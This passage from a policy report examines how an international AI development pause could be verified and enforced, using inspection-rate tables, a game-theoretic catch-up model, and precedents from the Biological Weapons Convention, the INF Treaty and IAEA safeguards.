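| 5% | 46% | 20 months | 23 points |
| 10% | 72% | 10 months | 12 points |
| 20% | 93% | 5 months | 6 points |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 2 months | 2 points |

Doubling the number of visits halves the average time to find a violation, so the first extra inspectors bring the largest benefit. Doubling the chance that a visit reveals the violation has the same effect. If that chance were 50%, visiting 10% of sites would be no better than visiting 5% with perfect inspections.

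To find undeclared sites, governments need chip registers, satellites, informants and intelligence, because visits to declared sites won't reveal them. They also need a treaty that lets inspectors follow up leads from these sources.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

How quickly inspectors must find a violation depends on how long the cheating country would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower progresses largely by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

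However, both countries keep buying chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' models has stayed the same. The table combines Gan's catch-up times with the random inspections described above, counting only complete months.

| Secret programme starts | Time needed to catch up | Detection in time, 10% of sites a month | Detection in time, 20% of sites a month |
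|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 72% | 93% |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 57% | 83% |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 41% | 67% |

Detection does not have to be certain to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 points if both sides keep to a pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if its rival detects the cheating in time and an open race follows. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that doubts its rival's judgement would want much more monitoring.

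Monitoring also costs money, and on Gan's assumptions neither country would pay for more than the equivalent of visiting about 5% of sites a month. That much monitoring deters cheating as long as catching up takes at least 6.9 months. After about 19 months, catching up takes less time than that, and the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

Governments can make the agreement last longer. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep it going until at least month 31.8. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research, it would last until month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost. How long it lasts depends heavily on how fast compute grows, so limits on new chips should help as well. Plan A's five-year pause would need several of these measures together. An agreement between near equals is even harder to maintain. A follower six months behind but with as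 much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs, so these dates illustrate the problem and don't predict how long a treaty would last. The model may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a country that pauses loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the level at which that country paused. In Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while its rival cheated still reached the most advanced AI first. But the model also leaves out the danger of revealing secrets to inspectors, which could make governments less willing to sign.

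### What happened with weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

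Biology poses the same difficulty as AI because the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon. The case shows that informants are valuable, but also that a state can wait a long time for one. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it took well over a decade for one of them with such detailed knowledge to reach the West.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared sites, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits afterwards. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

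The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so finding a single banned missile was proof of a violation. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Inspectors might not have found the missile even if inspections had continued, because they could visit only declared sites. Under an AI treaty that allowed some training and banned the rest, finding a training run would not by itself prove a violation.

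Nuclear safeguards had the same weakness. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded with the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

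The IAEA also ties its inspections to how long a state would need to make a bomb. For separated plutonium, which a state could use within weeks, it aims to detect a diversion within a month. It allows a year for material that needs much more processing. An AI treaty could similarly require more frequent inspections as the catch-up time fell.

### Showing enough without showing too much

An inspection that reassures a rival may also help it. Inspectors who read a laboratory's training records could learn its best methods, and a list of every large data centre would help an enemy plan an attack. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to keep the agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this risk is the main reason arms control is rare.

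The Soviet factory in Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile that looked similar to one banned by the INF Treaty. The treaty's negotiators let American inspectors X-ray only enough of each missile to tell the two types apart. Devices for monitoring AI chips could be just as limited. A sensor might report only whether a chip was training a model, and keep its recording sealed unless there was an alarm.

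Both countries would have to trust the probe. If the United States built it, China would fear that it was sending secrets to Washington, and Americans would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss joint research, in which American and Chinese engineers could build a probe together from a public design and each government could take random samples apart to look for hidden parts. The two countries could first test it at one ordinary commercial data centre in each country, which would not require either government to limit anything or reveal a frontier model.

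Inspections can also be misused at home. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, for instance if one official could use the monitoring equipment to shut down chips. They suggest limiting checks to very large amounts of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Responding to a violation

Detection deters a state from breaking an agreement only if other governments respond to the violation. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993 for breaking its safeguards agreement. Governments negotiated for years but never agreed on a response strong enough to stop the programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

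In Gan's model, a country responds to a rival's cheating by restarting its own AI development. This threat is credible in the main example because restarting is worth 1 point to the country, while continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. The threat loses its credibility if a race is too dangerous. Gan also runs the model with the AI Futures Project's estimate that an immediate race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, and in that case the leading country would rather keep waiting than race. Its rival could then cheat without triggering a restart until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

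A treaty therefore needs milder penalties that a government would really use. The response to an alarm could go through these steps:

1. Inspectors send their evidence to both governments.
2. The accused government explains within a week and admits inspectors to the site. The treaty counts a refusal as a violation.
3. If the explanation fails, the other members stop supplying chips and shared technology.
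4. If the violation continues, they may resume the development that they had paused.

The third step works only if membership brings benefits that countries don't want to lose, such as the shared medical models suggested earlier. Wasil and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the IAEA and the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban also attract members by supporting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry.

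The speed of a penalty matters as much as its severity. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts until month 18.9 if the wronged country can restart work at once, but only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and month 10.9 if it takes two. Governments should therefore settle the penalties before they sign, and keep staff and chips ready to resume work. If one side repeatedly delays visits, or its chip counts stop matching the register, the other should ask for an explanation immediately rather than wait for the next annual review.
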